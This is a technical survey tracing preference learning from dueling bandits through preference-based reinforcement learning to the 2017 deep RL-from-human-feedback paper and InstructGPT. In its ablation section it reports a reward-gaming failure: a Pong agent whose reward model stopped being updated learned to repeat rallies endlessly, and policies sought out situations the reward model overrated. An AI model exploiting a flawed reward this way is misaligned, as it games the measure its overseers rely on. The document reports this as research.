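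An arm can be chosen as champion while its strength is still uncertain. Its opponent is the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of the chance of beating it. The champion's chance against itself is set at one half, so it plays itself only when every rival's optimistic estimate has fallen below one half.

The leading term of RUCB's regret is of order K log T, so it grows with the number of arms, K, rather than the number of pairs. Zoghi and colleagues call this surprising, since 64 arms form 2,016 pairs, each with its own unknown probability. Once RUCB has found the Condorcet winner, though, it mostly needs to check the other 63 arms against it.

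The full bound is weaker than its leading term alone. It also includes a constant term that does depend on all the pairs, and a start-up period that depends on α. For 16 arms and a 10% allowed chance of failure, the start-up period is about 15,000 rounds if α = 1. With α = 0.51, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments, it exceeds 10²⁷⁰ rounds. The theorem still holds at that setting, but it gives no useful limit on the regret of any run short enough to carry out.

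Zoghi and colleagues compared RUCB with earlier methods using 64 simple rankers from LETOR, a standard benchmark dataset for search. They ran each method 100 times for up to 4.5 million duels, and RUCB's average regret was less than half that of the strongest earlier method they tested. Yue and Joachims had earlier simulated users on queries from a Microsoft web-search dataset, using relevance grades to set the odds that a user would prefer each ranking. They described this as a first step towards experiments with real users.

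In 2012, Chapelle, Joachims, Radlinski and Yue analysed data from interleaving on live traffic at two commercial search engines. However, interleaving can also test one fixed pair of rankings, so its use is not evidence that a dueling bandit algorithm chose which rankings to compare.

The LETOR data also show why weaker assumptions matter. More than 97% of the subsets drawn from the 64 rankers had a Condorcet winner, regardless of subset size. The share with a complete order fell rapidly as the subsets grew, because some rankers beat each other in cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in every problem Zoghi and colleagues tested.

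### When no Condorcet winner exists

Other data have no Condorcet winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives the search dataset MSLR-WEB10k as an example. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) points out that a population can have cyclic preferences even if no individual does. If a third of users rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

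Researchers therefore borrowed other definitions of "best" from voting theory. The Borda winner is the arm with the highest chance of beating another arm picked at random. The Copeland winner is the arm that wins more than half the time against the largest number of other arms. At least one arm always meets each definition, though arms may tie.

Suppose A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. B has the highest Borda score, and all three tie under Copeland's rule. Suppose we then add an exact copy of B, which wins half its duels with the original.

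| Arm | Borda score | Arms beaten | Borda score with a copy of B | Arms beaten with a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | 1 | 0.567 | 2 |
| B | 0.550 | 1 | 0.533 | 1 |
| C | 0.425 | 1 | 0.367 | 1 |

A now wins under both rules, although nobody's preferences have changed. Dudík and colleagues consider this a serious flaw for a learner choosing among a huge set of policies, many of which may behave identically.

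They proposed the von Neumann winner instead. This is a set of probabilities for choosing among the arms, such that the random choice has at least an even chance of beating any single arm. In the example, the probabilities are 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. Against A, this mixture wins with probability

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5

The same calculation gives 0.5 against B and against C. If someone adds a copy of B, B and its copy can split B's 20%, and the mixture performs exactly as before.

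A von Neumann winner always exists. Suppose two players each secretly choose an arm, and the player whose arm wins the duel collects a point from the other. The rules are the same for both players, so neither has an advantage if both play perfectly. Von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore guarantees that some mixture of arms, the von Neumann winner, at least breaks even on average against any opponent. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture puts all its weight on that arm. Researchers have since returned to the idea in work on language models.

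The mixture's guarantee holds only on average over its random choices. When the mixture picks C in the example, users would still prefer B 75% of the time.

Researchers also disagree about whether the Condorcet winner is the right target even when it exists. An arm that narrowly beats every other can have a lower Borda score than one that narrowly loses to it but beats the rest by wide margins. Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner because users would choose it in a direct comparison, where the other arms are irrelevant. They add that finding the Borda winner needs no special theory, since an ordinary bandit algorithm can treat the result of a duel against a random opponent as a reward. Akash and colleagues counter that the Borda winner can reflect the underlying preferences better and is more robust to estimation errors.

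The choice of target also affects the regret a learner can achieve. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) proved that, with fixed preferences, regret for the Copeland winner must still grow at least logarithmically for any algorithm that does well on every problem of this kind. Akash and colleagues show that if an adversary can change the preferences from round to round, the best achievable order of regret for a Condorcet winner is √(KT), provided the same arm remains the winner throughout. For the Borda winner, no algorithm can guarantee an order below K^(1/3)T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

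### Sharper bounds

In *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) used the information that each duel provides to derive a lower bound on strong regret when a Condorcet winner exists. They also gave the first algorithm whose regret matches this bound as the number of rounds grows.

Weak regret allows a stronger guarantee, because exploration adds no regret as long as one of the two arms is the best. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, use this fact in an algorithm that keeps its current favourite in every screening duel and tests the other arms against it. They make the permitted chance of error four times smaller in each successive screening, so the expected regret from all future mistakes is finite. Total weak regret then stays bounded even if the duels continue forever, and the bound grows in proportion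 to the number of arms. The bound for an earlier algorithm of the same type grew with the square of that number unless the arms had a complete order. Strong regret still grows logarithmically, since testing any challenger adds to it.

Wang and Ding assign a regret of 1 to every round that incurs any, whatever the size of the gap. Their bound also depends on the smallest gap between any two arms, even if neither is the winner. In simulations where the winner's gap was 0.30, the algorithm's first stage did not finish within a million rounds when the gap between two losing arms was 0.05 or less. Given a lower limit on the winner's gap in advance, the algorithm can stop matches between closely matched losing arms early.

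A second result of 2026 concerns the number of duels needed to identify a Condorcet winner, regardless of regret. Suppose the winner beats arm A only 51% of the time, but arm B beats A 90% of the time. Either fact is enough to rule A out, but establishing the first with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 duels, while establishing the second takes ten. The learner first has to find B, though. In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) give an algorithm that balances the duels needed to find opponents like B against the duels those opponents save, with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Under the Bradley–Terry model this search can't help, because the best arm is always every other arm's strongest opponent.

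## How did reinforcement learning use preferences before deep networks?

A dueling bandit algorithm chooses from a fixed list, and each duel is independent of the others. A robot crossing a maze makes hundreds of choices in a row, and a person who prefers one crossing to another doesn't say which turns made it better. This is the temporal credit assignment problem. Treating each policy as one item on the list would avoid this problem, but a policy represented by even a small neural network has infinitely many possible parameter settings. Researchers published three other approaches in 2011 and 2012: ranking the actions available in each state, learning a score for whole trajectories, and keeping a probability distribution over the policies the person might have in mind.

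### Ranking the actions in a state

Cheng and colleagues (2011) ranked actions in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, and Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) developed the method in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One of their test problems was a simulated cancer treatment. The state is the size of a patient's tumour and the toxicity of the drugs so far, and the action is the next dose, at one of four levels. Each iteration of the method has four steps.

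1. Sample some states. In each one, try every dose several times, following the current policy for the rest of the treatment.
2. Compare the outcomes to find which dose in each pair did better in that state.
3. For each pair of doses, train a classifier to predict the better one from the state. Four doses form six pairs, so there are six classifiers.
4. In any new state, let each classifier vote for a dose. The new policy gives the dose with the most votes.

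This vote is Copeland's rule from the dueling bandit literature, applied separately in each state. Credit assignment is easy because the runs being compared start in the same state and differ in their first action. However, the method needs many runs. With 100 sampled states and ten runs per dose, one iteration takes 4,000 simulated treatments. The simulator must also be able to start from any state.

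The cancer problem also shows why a numerical reward can be awkward. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out that a treatment should avoid the patient's death no matter what. An infinitely negative reward breaks ordinary algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. With comparisons, a treatment that the patient survives can be preferred to one that the patient doesn't, without assigning a number to death.

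However, Fürnkranz and colleagues derived these comparisons from utilities they observed for the simulated trajectories, rather than asking doctors to make them. The experiments therefore tested whether an algorithm could learn from comparisons, but not whether people could supply them.

In a parallel line of work, people rated single actions with numbers. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes this work. In TAMER, introduced by Knox and Stone in 2009, a trainer watches the agent and marks its actions as −1, 0 or +1. The agent learns to predict these marks and takes the action with the highest prediction. Like RLHF, TAMER used a learned model of human reward, but it did not use comparisons. It treats a trainer's mark as a fixed property of the state and action. A later method, COACH, is based on the view that marks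 also depend on how well the agent is currently doing, since trainers give less praise for the same action as the agent improves.

### Scoring whole trajectories

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train swarms of small robots. A swarm's designer knows what the group should achieve but often not what each robot should do, so she cannot write a reward for one robot or demonstrate its task. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot fits a utility function to the rankings. It then uses this function to search for a better policy to demonstrate.

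The utility function needs a description of each trajectory. Akrour and colleagues grouped similar combinations of sensor readings and motor commands into clusters, and described a trajectory by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. They didn't use the weights of the robot's neural network, because a tiny change in them can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else. The robot can compute the fractions from its own log, without a map or a simulator. The utility is a weighted sum of these fractions. It scores the whole trajectory, so there is no need to work out which action deserved the credit.

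In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's rankings directly, without learning a utility function. When the researchers fitted the utility to the network weights instead of the time fractions, it learned very little. The 39 demonstrations required more than 39 comparisons because the expert placed each new policy in a ranking of all the earlier ones. Placing a policy among 38 others can take six comparisons, even with an efficient search.

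### One iteration of APRIL

*APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), reduced the expert's work. The expert compares each new demonstration only with the best one so far, and the algorithm chooses demonstrations partly by how informative her answer is likely to be.

One of their tasks was mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Suppose there are only three clusters, for the valley floor, the lower slope and the upper slope. The best trajectory so far is b = (0.8, 0.2, 0), meaning the car spent 80% of its time on the valley floor and 20% on the lower slope.

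**Demonstrate and rank.** The car demonstrates v = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The expert prefers it to b, so v becomes the best so far.

**Fit the weights.** APRIL looks for a list of weights w, one per cluster, that scores the better trajectory in each ranking at least 1 point higher than the worse one. It minimises

F(w) = ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ, where w·(better − worse) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for each ranking

The first term keeps the weights small. Each ξ measures how far a ranking falls short of the 1-point lead, and C, which the researchers set to 100, penalizes shortfalls heavily. With one ranking, the solution is w = (−1.67, 1.67, 0), which gives v a score of 0 and b a score of −1.

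To choose the next demonstration, the car tries out variations of its policy without the expert. Suppose one produces p = (0.4, 0.6, 0) and another produces q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The fitted weights give p a score of 0.33 and q a score of 0. But the upper slope has zero weight only because the car has never shown it to the expert.

APRIL therefore considers every list of weights that agrees with the rankings so far. The expected utility of selection of a candidate x is

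EUS(x) = E[max(w·x, w·v)]

where the average is over those lists of weights. It is the expected utility of whichever trajectory the expert would keep after comparing x with v. A candidate scores well if it is probably good, or if it has a fair chance of being much better than v.

Computing this average is impractical with many clusters, so APRIL fits the weights twice more, once as if x had beaten v and once as if it had lost. If these fits give weights w⁺ and w⁻, with minimum values F⁺ and F⁻, the approximation is

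AEUS(x) = (w⁺·x) / F⁺ + (w⁻·v) / F⁻

Dividing by F is a rough substitute for multiplying by the probability of each answer. An answer that fits badly with the earlier rankings needs large weights or large shortfalls, so its F is high and it contributes little.

| Candidate | Score of x if x wins | F⁺ | Score of v if v wins | F⁻ | AEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, more time on the lower slope | 1.00 | 25.0 | 0.00 | 136.1 | 0.04 |
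| q, some time on the upper slope | −0.67 | 11.1 | 1.67 | 11.1 | 0.09 |

The car demonstrates q because the earlier ranking already suggests that p would beat v. That ranking is equally consistent with q beating v or losing to it. When a policy can produce different trajectories, APRIL averages the criterion over several runs.

### What a couple of dozen rankings bought

On both mountain car and a version of the cancer problem, APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's own performance, so it began with a good trajectory, while APRIL received one bit of information per demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after about seven iterations on mountain car and two on the cancer problem. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, did not catch up on either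 task within the iterations tested. Akrour and colleagues concluded that a couple of dozen rankings can be enough.

In both tasks, the expert was a computer rule. For cancer, it ranked treatments by the sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months, with lower sums ranked higher. The researchers had written this numerical score themselves, and it was free of the fatigue and inconsistency that can affect a human expert. The policies were small, with 37 adjustable numbers for the car and 397 for the treatment. The same researchers later tried the approach on a physical robot, the e-puck, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

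### Margins instead of probabilities

APRIL fits its weights with a ranking support-vector machine, a method from search-engine research. It uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d), where d is the preferred trajectory's utility minus the other's. The Bradley–Terry loss is −ln σ(d). When d is 2, the hinge loss is zero, so the pair no longer affects the weights, but the Bradley–Terry loss is still 0.13 and would fall further if d grew.

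More importantly, the Bradley–Terry model and the hinge loss treat inconsistent judges differently. Suppose a judge compares the same two trajectories ten times and prefers the first one seven times. The Bradley–Terry estimate of its lead is ln(7/3), or 0.85. If the judge prefers it nine times, the estimate rises to ln 9, or 2.20. The hinge loss gives a lead of 1 in both cases, provided the penalty on large weights is small. It has no probability model, so it can't use the judge's consistency to measure how much better one trajectory is. This limitation mattered little for APRIL, because its simulated expert compared each pair only once and was always consistent.

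Wirth and colleagues list seven ways in which researchers had turned the lead d into a loss or a likelihood:

| Name | Treatment of the lead d |
|---|---|
| Ranking SVM | Penalises any lead below 1 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Favours larger leads without limit, and counts a negative lead double |
| Cumulative | Converts d to a probability with the normal curve, as Thurstone did |
| Sigmoid | Converts d to a probability with the logistic curve, as in the Bradley–Terry model |
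| 0/1 | Considers only whether the preferred trajectory scores higher |
| Combined | Mixes the 0/1 rule with a small share of the logistic curve |
| Integrated piecewise | Uses a probability that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, averaged over an unknown level of noise |

The ranking SVM has the most entries, including both papers by Akrour and colleagues. The only entry for the plain logistic curve is the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) introduced the combined version, which gives the logistic curve a weight of only 1/n when there are n comparisons. The Bradley–Terry likelihood was therefore an uncommon choice in this field, although statisticians had been using it for decades.

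### A belief about the target policy

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory looks more like what that policy would do from the same starting state. The learner starts with a broad probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after each answer from the expert, without fitting a utility function.

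For a candidate target θ, let D₁ and D₂ be the expected distances between the two trajectories shown and the trajectories that θ would produce. The distance adds up the differences in states and actions, step by step. The model is

P(expert prefers trajectory 1) = Φ((D₂ − D₁) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets how often the expert errs. If σ = 1 and trajectory 1 is closer to the target by 1 unit, the expert prefers it 84% of the time. Suppose the learner considers two targets equally likely, and the other one gives trajectory 1 only a 31% chance. If the expert chooses trajectory 1, the probability of the first target rises from 50% to 84 / (84 + 31), or 73%.

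Akrour and colleagues needed trajectories long enough to summarise a whole behaviour. Wilson and colleagues used short clips, typically of ten time steps, because people can judge them more easily. Wilson and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the clips:

- Query by disagreement draws two policies at random from the current distribution and asks about their clips if they differ enough.
- Expected belief change generates many pairs and picks the one whose answer should alter the distribution most. It was usually slightly better, but about ten times slower to compute.

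On mountain car, the learner needed more than 500 randomly chosen queries to match the performance it reached with 50 chosen by expected belief change. Many policies on this task behave almost identically, so the two behaviors in a random pair were often hard to tell apart, and later queries repeated earlier ones. Active selection also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a cart. It made little difference in balancing a bicycle or in swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, which took only 25 random queries. The benefit of active selection thus depends heavily on how informative random pairs are.

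These experiments also used an automated expert, which made random errors according to the same formula that the learner assumed. A real person might prefer a solution very different from the one she had in mind, and the model would count that preference as evidence for the wrong target. Wirth and colleagues add that a meaningful distance between trajectories is hard to define in many tasks.

### Few guarantees, and small tasks

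None of these methods had a general bound on regret or on the number of comparisons. Akrour and colleagues proved in 2011 that their first method converges, but only on RiverSwim, an artificial task in which an agent must travel right along a row of N states. A random change to the best policy so far has a probability of at least 1/(eN), or about 1.8% for 20 states, of producing one that gets exactly one state further. If the bonus for exploration is small enough, the algorithm then selects the improved policy. APRIL had no such proof. Choosing queries by the exact expected utility of selection is provably close to optimal in some settings, but Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that their approximation loses this guarantee. Wilson and colleagues supported their query rules only with experiments.

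Busa-Fekete and colleagues came closest to the dueling bandit tradition in 2013 and 2014. They treated a set of candidate policies as arms and used Hoeffding's inequality to discard those that were very probably inferior. This controls errors in choosing among the candidates, but they come from an evolutionary search, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that any of them is good. The method also needs many comparisons because it can't reuse answers about old policies to judge new ones. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) names a later algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, as the first in the field with solid regret guarantees.

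Wirth and colleagues report that the leading methods typically needed between 5 and 40 preferences on standard toy problems, but they warn that results are hard to compare because papers rarely used the same version of a task. They also knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states. Harder tasks needed far more data. For a chess program, Wirth and Fürnkranz extracted preferences from experts' annotations of recorded games. The program's best results came close to those of a near-optimal handwritten evaluation function, but they required 2.12 million preferences, even though the program described each position with only 15 features preselected by the researchers.

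## What did the 2017 deep reinforcement learning paper keep, and what did it change?

Christiano and colleagues wanted to use comparisons on much larger problems: Atari games, with only the screen image as input, and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. The policies for these tasks are deep neural networks, and training one can take hundreds or thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone could judge. The researchers therefore had people compare a small sample of the behaviour and used a reward model to score the rest, much as Akrour and colleagues had used their utility function. The new difficulty was making this work when both the policy and the reward model were neural networks.

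### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes side by side.

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the recorded trajectories and shows them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

These processes run in parallel. The policy keeps training while a person compares two clips, and the reward model is updated along the way, so the reward for the same action can change during training. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which repeatedly shift the policy's probabilities towards actions that led to more reward, because these methods had worked with changing rewards before. They kept the usual settings except for a small bonus that keeps the robots' actions varied, since without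 enough variety a policy might stop exploring while the reward model was still changing.

At first the policy acts at random. A quarter of the robot comparisons, and 500 of the Atari ones, come from this stage. The rate of comparisons then gradually falls. For the robots, it drops to half its initial value after 2 million frames and to a fifth after 8 million. This schedule gives the reward model a reasonable start but saves some comparisons for situations that only a better policy will reach.

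### From a choice between clips to a reward for each step

Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took an average of three to five seconds per query. If they called a tie, the system counted half a win for each clip. This resembles Zermelo's treatment of draws in chess, but without the doubling that inflated his sample size. The system discarded pairs that contractors could not compare.

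The reward model gives a predicted reward to every time step. Adding these up over a clip gives the clip's total, R, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two totals into a probability:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

Suppose two clips have three steps each. The reward model gives the steps of clip 1 rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and those of clip 2 rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.0 and 1.0, so the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is 73%. If the person picks clip 2, training lowers the total for clip 1 and raises the total for clip 2. One answer isn't enough to tell which step mattered, but similar steps appear in many other clips, and the network is trained to fit all the answers together.

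A neural network replaces the weighted sum of features in the older logistic regression. On Atari, the network takes the last four screen images as input, rather than features chosen by the researchers.

The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The probability becomes

P(clip 1 preferred) = 0.9 × σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05

Suppose clip 1 scores 10 points higher than clip 2, but a contractor picks clip 2 by mistake. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, that answer adds about 10 to the loss, and a few such mistakes could distort the rewards. With the adjustment, no single answer can add more than about 3. The researchers made the adjustment because they reasoned that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the better clip is.

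Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, had made nearly the opposite assumption. In their model, a person can err only if the gap in utility between two demonstrations is below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a 75% chance of a correct answer, and any gap above 1 guarantees one. They treated the threshold as variable, because with a fixed one a single large mistake could rule out the true utility function. They also found that simulated users made more mistakes when the learner underestimated their competence, because it learned more slowly and showed them less relevant demonstrations.

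Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models instead of one, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all. They rescaled each model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, then used the average of the three as the policy's reward. In principle, rescaling doesn't change which policy is best. To stop the models from memorising the answers, the researchers set aside about 37% of the data for each one and adjusted the penalty on large weights until the loss on the held-out data was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

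### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The three reward models also help choose which pairs of clips people compare. The system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, has each reward model predict the winner of each pair, and shows the pairs on which the predictions vary most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) writes this variation as p(1 − p), where p is the share of reward models that predict the first clip will win. With three models, the value is 0 when they all agree and 2/9 when they split two to one, so this measure can identify the disputed pairs but cannot rank them.

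Choosing comparisons by disagreement also ignores how useful the answer would be. The reward models may disagree about two clips of a robot lying on its back in slightly different positions, but knowing which clip is better would do little to help a policy learn to walk. APRIL's criterion, expected utility of selection, took account of how good the resulting behaviour might be. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation. They said the ideal criterion would be the expected value of information, which they left to future work.

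### What the comparisons bought

Most of the experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. They covered the score on the Atari screen, and they no longer ended episodes when a robot fell, because that would have revealed that falling is bad. For comparison, they also had a program answer the queries by checking which clip had the higher true reward.

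The human evaluators worked from written instructions. For the one-legged Hopper robot, contractors were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, using the centre's height as a tiebreaker. For Atari, they were told to play the game for five minutes, then pick the clip in which "better things happen". These experiments therefore tested whether people could convey a known goal through comparisons. They are weaker evidence that the method can capture preferences nobody has written down.

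On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward, although training was less stable. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful as one computed from the true reward and equally useful. On the task with the four-legged Ant, human comparisons worked clearly better than computed ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prioritize the robot standing upright. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, whereas the others average five, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the eight tasks.

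With 1,400 computed comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the agent is rewarded earlier. One conference reviewer found this unsatisfying because computed comparisons contain only information already in the true reward. Another reviewer suspected that people judge how promising a situation looks as well as what happens in the clip. That might explain the advantage of human feedback on some tasks, but not the advantage of computed comparisons. The conference version of the paper adds that the scale of the rewards or the bonus for varied actions may have played a part.

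The seven Atari games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each. Human feedback usually did as well as the same number of computed comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 computed ones. The results varied by game:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 computed comparisons matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, computed comparisons eventually got near that level, but more slowly. With human feedback, the Qbert agent never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.
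- On Space Invaders and Breakout, computed comparisons produced substantial improvement but never caught up.
- On Enduro, a racing game, human feedback did better than the standard algorithm trained on the true score. Random exploration rarely overtakes another car, so that algorithm seldom earned a reward, while people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

Leike and colleagues wrote in their post about the work that the system "failed to work at all" on a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout.

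The researchers then trained three behaviours for which no reward existed. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and, according to OpenAI, about 70 hours of simulated experience. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves and offered videos as evidence, since there was no true reward to measure. These demonstrations show what the method can do, but not how often it would fail on a new task.

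People saw very little of what the agents did. An Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, and the 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips that people compared contained 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the run.

### What happened without each part

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran these tests with computer-generated comparisons, using 700 per robotics task and 5,500 per game.

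The most obvious damage came when the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and the reward model had to extrapolate. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike and colleagues explain that a reward model without feedback on new situations can overestimate their reward, which leads the policy to seek them out. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue alongside reinforcement learning. In the main Atari experiments, they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that older answers would not outweigh newer ones.

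Choosing pairs by disagreement among the three reward models was much less clearly useful. On some tasks, it did worse than choosing pairs at random. On mountain car, by contrast, Wilson and colleagues had needed about ten times as many random queries as selected ones. This difference may be partly because their random queries came from policies drawn from the learner's initial distribution, which ignored the expert's earlier answers. In the 2017 system, even a random pair came from a policy that had already learned from earlier answers, so it was more likely to show relevant behaviour. It is also plausible that three reward models measure uncertainty poorly, or that a disputed pair is not always informative, and the ablation does not separate these explanations.

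Later papers still used disagreement to choose queries, despite the mixed result. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement sampling because it had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison of methods. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) queries a person only when disagreement within its ensemble exceeds a threshold.

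On the robotics tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip. For longer clips, the time they took was roughly proportional to the clip's length, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

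### Where the parts came from

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues' work of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of eliciting feedback closely follows that of Wilson and colleagues. They credited the loss to Bradley and Terry and compared the learned rewards to Elo's chess ratings. The table compares their choices with those of the two papers from 2012.

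| | Akrour and colleagues (APRIL) | Wilson and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge compares | A whole trajectory with the best one so far | Two short clips from the same starting state | Two short clips, usually from different starting states |
| What the learner fits | A weighted sum of time fractions | A distribution over target policies | A neural network that rewards each step |
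| How it treats an answer | Margin loss | Normal curve | Logistic curve, with 10% random answers |
| How it picks queries | Approximate expected utility of selection | Disagreement between policies, or expected belief change | Disagreement between reward models |
| Who answers in the experiments | A computer rule | A simulated expert | Contractors, the researchers and a computer rule |

Comparing clips instead of whole trajectories made it practical to collect large numbers of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, using less than ten times as much human time.

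Dropping the shared starting state was riskier. Wilson and colleagues could reset their simulator to any state, but a random arrangement of pixels is not a state that an Atari game could reach. Clips from different moments are harder to compare fairly, because one agent may start in a better position. Contractors were instructed to ignore how the agent got into its situation and to judge only what happened in the clip. No algorithm in Wirth and colleagues' survey could handle such comparisons, and the 2017 system had no theory for them, but it worked with them in practice.

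Neither the 2017 paper nor APRIL cites any dueling bandit papers. The 2017 paper is connected to that research indirectly, through its citation of *Programming by Feedback*, which describes Yue and Joachims's work on search engines as an early example of learning interactively from users' preferences. But Akrour and colleagues took their rule for choosing demonstrations from Viappiani and Boutilier's research on recommendation systems, and Christiano and colleagues likened their own rule to one from a 2014 paper on active reward learning for robots.

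Dueling bandits seem to be a parallel line of research that shares the mathematics of comparisons with RLHF but is not a direct source of it. Each main part of the 2017 method has a documented source elsewhere. An informal influence is still possible, because a reference list shows only the influences that authors acknowledge.

### Experiments in place of bounds

The paper contains no bound on regret or sample complexity. The researchers instead set an experimental standard, which was that if some reward function generates the preferences, the agent should earn nearly as much of that reward as an agent trained on it directly. One reviewer recommended acceptance but noted "little theory and no guarantees". The other two doubted that the method differed enough from earlier preference-based reinforcement learning. The researchers described scale as their key contribution.

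Regret, as dueling bandit theorists define it, would have been an odd measure here, since contractors are paid to watch bad clips and a simulated robot can fall over without harm. Sample complexity would have been more relevant, but in its place the paper has only learning curves for different numbers of comparisons, which can't be used to work out how many comparisons a new task will need.

In the longer version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues gave an economic reason for not trying much harder to reduce the number of human comparisons needed. An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor, which cost about $25. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further reductions were already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost almost as much as labour.

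The arithmetic supports that conclusion in this case. Watching all 50 million steps of a run at normal speed would take over 900 hours and cost about $6,700 at the same wage, so the reward model had already removed nearly all of the labour cost. A query rule that halved the remaining comparisons would have saved $18 out of $61. However, the conclusion depends on judges being paid little. If the task needed a specialist at $100 an hour, the same five hours would cost $500, twenty times the cost of the computing, and halving the comparisons would save $250 on every run.

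## What changed between the 2017 paper and InstructGPT?

In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, applied its method to language models. Unlike the 2017 agents, which started out acting at random, a language model can already write fluent text before receiving human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how they trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on Reddit summaries, using larger models built like GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 itself to follow the instructions that OpenAI's customers typed, and called the result InstructGPT.

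| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Continuing text in a given style; summaries | Summaries of Reddit posts | Following instructions |
| Largest model trained with feedback | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Question to the labeller | Which of four is best? | Which of two is better? | Rank four to nine answers |
| Human judgments | 5,000 for a style; up to 60,000 for summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |

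### One prompt, one answer

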